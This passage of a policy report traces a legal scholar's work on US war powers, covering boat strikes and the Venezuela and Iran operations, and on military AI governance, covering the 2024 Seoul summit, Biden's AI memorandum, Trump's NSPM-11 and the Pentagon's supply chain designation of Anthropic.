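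The strikes had killed 64 people by the 60-day deadline of November 3, 2025, according to Roll Call (2025). A senior official told the Washington Examiner that the strikes were not "hostilities" because drones carried out most of them, too far from the boats for the crews to endanger Americans. The administration was thus claiming to be in an armed conflict with the cartels but not in hostilities with them. The two terms come from different bodies of law, so this is not strictly a contradiction. But Bridgeman had warned the House about this kind of argument, and her proposed definition, which covered drones, would have ruled it out. The strikes continued and had killed at least 248 people by early December 2026, CBS News reported.

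### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that reportedly killed about 80 people. The administration emphasized that the operation was law enforcement. Bridgeman, Schmitt and Goodman replied that it was also an unlawful use of force and had started an armed conflict between the two countries. Fighting between states, unlike fighting with a gang, does not have to be prolonged or intense to count as an armed conflict.

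The war with Iran began on February 28. The next day the Reiss Center listed a podcast in which Bridgeman discussed how presidents had stretched their war powers over the preceding decades. In an April analysis of the conduct of the war, according to the Reiss Center, she, Goodman and Schmitt examined the legal justifications that Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, had offered for Trump's threats against civilian infrastructure. The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks on such infrastructure unless it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

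Trump had filed his 48-hour report on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. That day the White House wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects that argument. US forces struck Iran again in June and July. The Reiss Center's *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project* lists new reports on June 12, June 29 and July 10, in which Trump presented the strikes as responses to specific Iranian attacks on a US helicopter or on merchant ships. Reagan's reports from the Tanker War followed much the same pattern. If each new report starts a new 60-day clock, a president can keep fighting for well over 60 days without a vote in Congress.

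## Military AI and the 2024 AI memorandum

Just Security has covered AI since 2020. Its archive of that coverage lists more than 150 articles and podcasts up to November 2026, on subjects including autonomous weapons, chip exports and elections. Bridgeman has a byline on two of them, a September 2024 post on military AI and a March 2026 article on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

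Brianna Rosen, Bridgeman's co-author on the 2024 post, has written much more of Just Security's AI coverage than Bridgeman has. Rosen is a senior fellow at the site and spent a decade in the US government, partly at the NSC. She introduced the site's 2023 symposium on AI governance and has written about AI in drone warfare and in Gaza.

Just Security's 2024 post *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI* briefly introduces videos from a summit in Seoul where both of them had spoken. Bridgeman made her argument about military AI at the summit itself.

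### The panel in Seoul

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring governments together with companies, academics and civil society groups. The first took place in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul on September 9 and 10, 2024. More than 2,000 experts from over 90 countries attended the Seoul summit, according to the Just Security podcast episode *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024).

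On the first day, the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs and ELAC, an Oxford research institute, held a panel on putting principles into practice. The speakers were Bridgeman, Kenneth Payne of King's College London, Toni Erskine of the Australian National University, and Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain at the Special Competitive Studies Project (ELAC, 2024). Rosen, who chaired the panel, asked them how decision-makers could turn principles for governing AI into concrete action around the world.

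Rosen's article on the summit, Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), quotes Bridgeman as saying that putting responsible AI principles into practice can bring efficiency, effectiveness and legitimacy. She then called transparency "an enabler of trust" in AI systems, and added that trust "can foster faster adoption of those capabilities". This gives officials who think safeguards slow them down a reason to be open about their AI systems, since openness could help them get those systems into use sooner.

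She didn't specify in either sentence whose trust she meant, which matters because so much military work is secret. A commander can read classified test results before relying on a targeting tool, and close allies may see some of them, but the public sees only what the government releases. The argument is therefore easiest to accept when it concerns the military's own trust, which doesn't require public disclosure.

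Rosen proposed that governments disclose more by publishing redacted versions of their policies on AI in national security, including those on decisions to use force. They could also collect case studies of responsible use and work out together how international law applies to particular systems. She said on the podcast that some of these steps came up on the panel but didn't say who suggested them, so they can't be attributed to Bridgeman. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly recommends that states protect sensitive operational information but be clearer about how they test and monitor their systems.

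That answers part of the secrecy problem. But an enemy would also want the facts that would most increase public trust, such as how often a tool misidentifies a target and in what conditions. Governments can publish their test methods fairly safely, but they will probably show the results only to legislators and allies, if to anyone.

Lyons raised a different difficulty when he told the panel that there was an innovation race and that "the first mover will assign those values". If he is right, a rival may set the rules while a country stops to explain its systems. One reply is Bridgeman's argument that openness could save time. Lyons agreed with her that trust was important, and wanted operators to try out different governance models quickly in controlled settings.

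Events since then suggest that a military can adopt AI quickly without much public trust. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war on Iran and used AI to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and put together strike packages, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). A critical article in The Nation described a Pentagon AI strategy that treats delays and procedural safeguards as liabilities. Bridgeman said only that trust can speed adoption, so these events don't refute her, but they do make her argument less likely to persuade the officials it seems meant for.

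### What the summit produced

The Seoul summit ended with a "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document endorsed by 61 countries, including the United States. It covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons. It says that humans remain responsible for these systems and that states should review their legality and use them in line with international law.

About 30 of the governments present did not endorse the Blueprint, including China, which had endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague a year earlier. Russia and Israel did not endorse it either. Rosen thought the result disappointing but not surprising, and warned against reading it as a lack of concern. She reported that Chinese representatives in one session privately expressed worry about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint "an incremental step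 forward" and said many countries might drop out if the process moved too fast.

The third REAIM summit followed in early 2026, and Just Security then published an article by Zena Assaad about AI hype at the meeting. Governments also discussed military AI in informal exchanges at the United Nations that June. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warned that militaries were rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

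### The 2024 AI memorandum

On October 24, 2024, about six weeks after the Seoul summit, the Biden White House released its National Security Memorandum on AI. The administration's existing rules for AI in government did not cover national security systems. The memorandum's three aims were to keep the United States ahead in AI, to use AI across military and intelligence work, and to build international partnerships and norms. It also directed agencies to use AI in line with US and international law.

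Most of the detailed restrictions were in a companion document, the AI framework, which officials could update without rewriting the memorandum. The NSC's Deputies Committee was responsible for approving the framework.

The day after the memorandum's release, Just Security published *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a forum of comments from ten experts, under the site's own name. Bridgeman was co-editor-in-chief but not one of the ten, and their opinions are not evidence of hers.

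The framework prohibited some uses of AI altogether, including making the final decision on a person's immigration status and targeting someone solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at NYU, pointed out that the word "solely" left a large loophole, because an agency can usually find some other reason for its interest in a person.

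The memorandum classed other uses as "high-impact" if an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, human rights, safety or other democratic values. These included putting people on watchlists, deciding asylum claims, and using facial recognition or monitoring social media within the United States. Each agency also had to draw up its own inventory.

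For high-impact uses, agencies had to follow minimum practices. They had to:

- assess the quality of the data and whether it suited the system's purpose;
- test the system and reduce bias;
- train the people using it;
- keep monitoring it after deployment.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards. The national security adviser would receive a report of each waiver, and the public would learn the total number. Civil liberties and privacy officials also had to describe the waivers in their annual reports. Patel doubted the annual reports would reveal much, since earlier ones had often been "sanitized" and short on detail.

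### The dispute over outside oversight

Ashley Deeks, who held Bridgeman's former NSC post under Biden, credited the administration with taking the problem seriously. She worried that national security AI is a "double black box" because the algorithms are hard to understand and agencies use them in secret operations. She therefore wanted agencies to justify their decisions to people outside the work, but the memorandum did not require them to report anything to Congress. She suggested that the NSC lead a joint review of high-impact operations, similar to the reported process for targeted killings, and that waivers from the review be hard to get.

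Patel and Patrick Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union, also objected that agencies would be supervising themselves. Both thought the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, should have a role. Toomey added that people harmed by a mistaken AI decision would get no notice and have little chance of a remedy. Patel cited the Department of Homeland Security's internal privacy and civil rights offices, which she said lacked authority and support from the department's leaders and consistently failed to check abuses such as religious profiling.

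Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the United States should be careful not to restrict its own agencies and companies too much, because China would not respect American limits. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, because nobody could yet foresee all the advantages of such a new technology.

These positions are partly compatible. Pugh was mainly concerned with what the rules forbid, while the other three wanted someone independent to check whether agencies follow them. Congress could receive every waiver without banning any use. Pugh's side still has some reason for caution, because outside reviewers take time and may press for tighter limits once they see the details. But Patel's example from Homeland Security is a strong reason not to leave the checking to an agency's own staff.

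### Trump's replacement

Patel and Pugh both foresaw that a new president might discard the memorandum. Donald Trump did so on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum doesn't name the AI framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it.

NSPM-11 has no comparable lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. It bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, though a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, add a classified annex and update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He made commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties.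 Neither his memorandum nor Biden's requires reports to Congress.

The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military relies on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The only waivers it mentions allow an agency to keep such a contract for up to a year.

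Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations both praised the memo's emphasis on accountability. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change" but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out the policy.

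Horowitz has a point about the principle, since both presidents held humans responsible for what AI systems do. But their practical safeguards differed. Biden published his list of prohibited uses, while Trump left much of the detail to later documents, one of them classified. Critics who had found Biden's rules too secretive had little reason to see this as an improvement.

### Bridgeman on the Anthropic dispute

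The section on suppliers grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, an AI model the military used widely. According to Nguyen, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

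Bridgeman responded on March 2 in Just Security with *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*. She assumed Hegseth was relying on a statute, section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. She thought it highly unlikely that Anthropic met that test. The two sides had disagreed over terms of use, and Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which would be odd if Claude were dangerous.

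She mainly argued that even a valid designation would have narrow effects. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a company from bidding for certain contracts and tell other contractors not to hire it as a subcontractor for that work. This applies only to national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, and not to routine payroll or personnel software. It also does not stop a defense contractor from using Claude in its own offices or investing in Anthropic.

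She called the law "a procurement authority, not a sanctions authority", and contrasted it with a 2018 statute that bars the government from dealing with companies that merely use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. The contrast showed that Congress knew how to write a broad ban and had not written one here. She urged Congress not to let Hegseth abuse the narrower power.

Quartz (2026) reported that the Pentagon's formal letters, dated the next day, invoked both section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bridgeman's article did not address the 2018 act, and the courts have since reached different results under the two laws.

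In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge struck down the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law grounds (Gellis and Masnick, Techdirt, *supply chain risk*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation under the 2018 act, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That ruling did not test Bridgeman's reading of section 3252. Other lawyers, writing in Lawfare, had read the statute in much the same way.

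The government's best answer to Bridgeman is the concern behind NSPM-11 that a supplier able to change or withdraw a system in wartime creates a real risk, even if it is American and has no hostile intent. That concern could justify choosing another supplier or insisting on different contract terms, but it is much harder to see how it justifies telling a defense contractor what software to use in its own business.

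The dispute also fits the view Bridgeman expressed in Seoul, that adoption depends on trust. Until shortly before the designation, Anthropic had the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, and defense staff liked it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon risked losing that system because the two could not agree on who should control how it was used. More transparency would probably not have helped, though, since each side knew quite well what the other wanted.

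Bridgeman's article is about the limits of a cabinet secretary's power. It takes no position on whether Claude should help operate autonomous weapons or whether a company should be able to forbid it, questions much further from the rest of her work. Just Security's AI archive lists nothing by her on NSPM-11. According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security, she and two co-authors published an article on regulating social media platforms in April 2025, but that concerned technology policy more broadly.

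### Connections with her earlier work

Bridgeman herself drew one connection between AI and her earlier legal work in her 2019 article on wartime detention and predictive algorithms. Other connections are easy to see but are inferences from her record.

The administration's reason for excluding the boat strikes from "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution would also cover autonomous weapons. The definition of "hostilities" that Bridgeman proposed to the House would make that reasoning harder to defend.

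Bridgeman's years at the NSC are relevant to Deeks's proposal for a joint review of high-impact AI. The Lawyers Group, or a similar group, could examine a new targeting system. But such a review could also develop the weakness Bridgeman described to the House if each approval became a precedent for the next.

Bridgeman's research also suggests caution about reporting to Congress on AI, which Deeks wanted. If agencies had to report high-impact AI uses, their reports might be as vague as many 48-hour reports unless Congress specified the required contents and the consequences of leaving them out.
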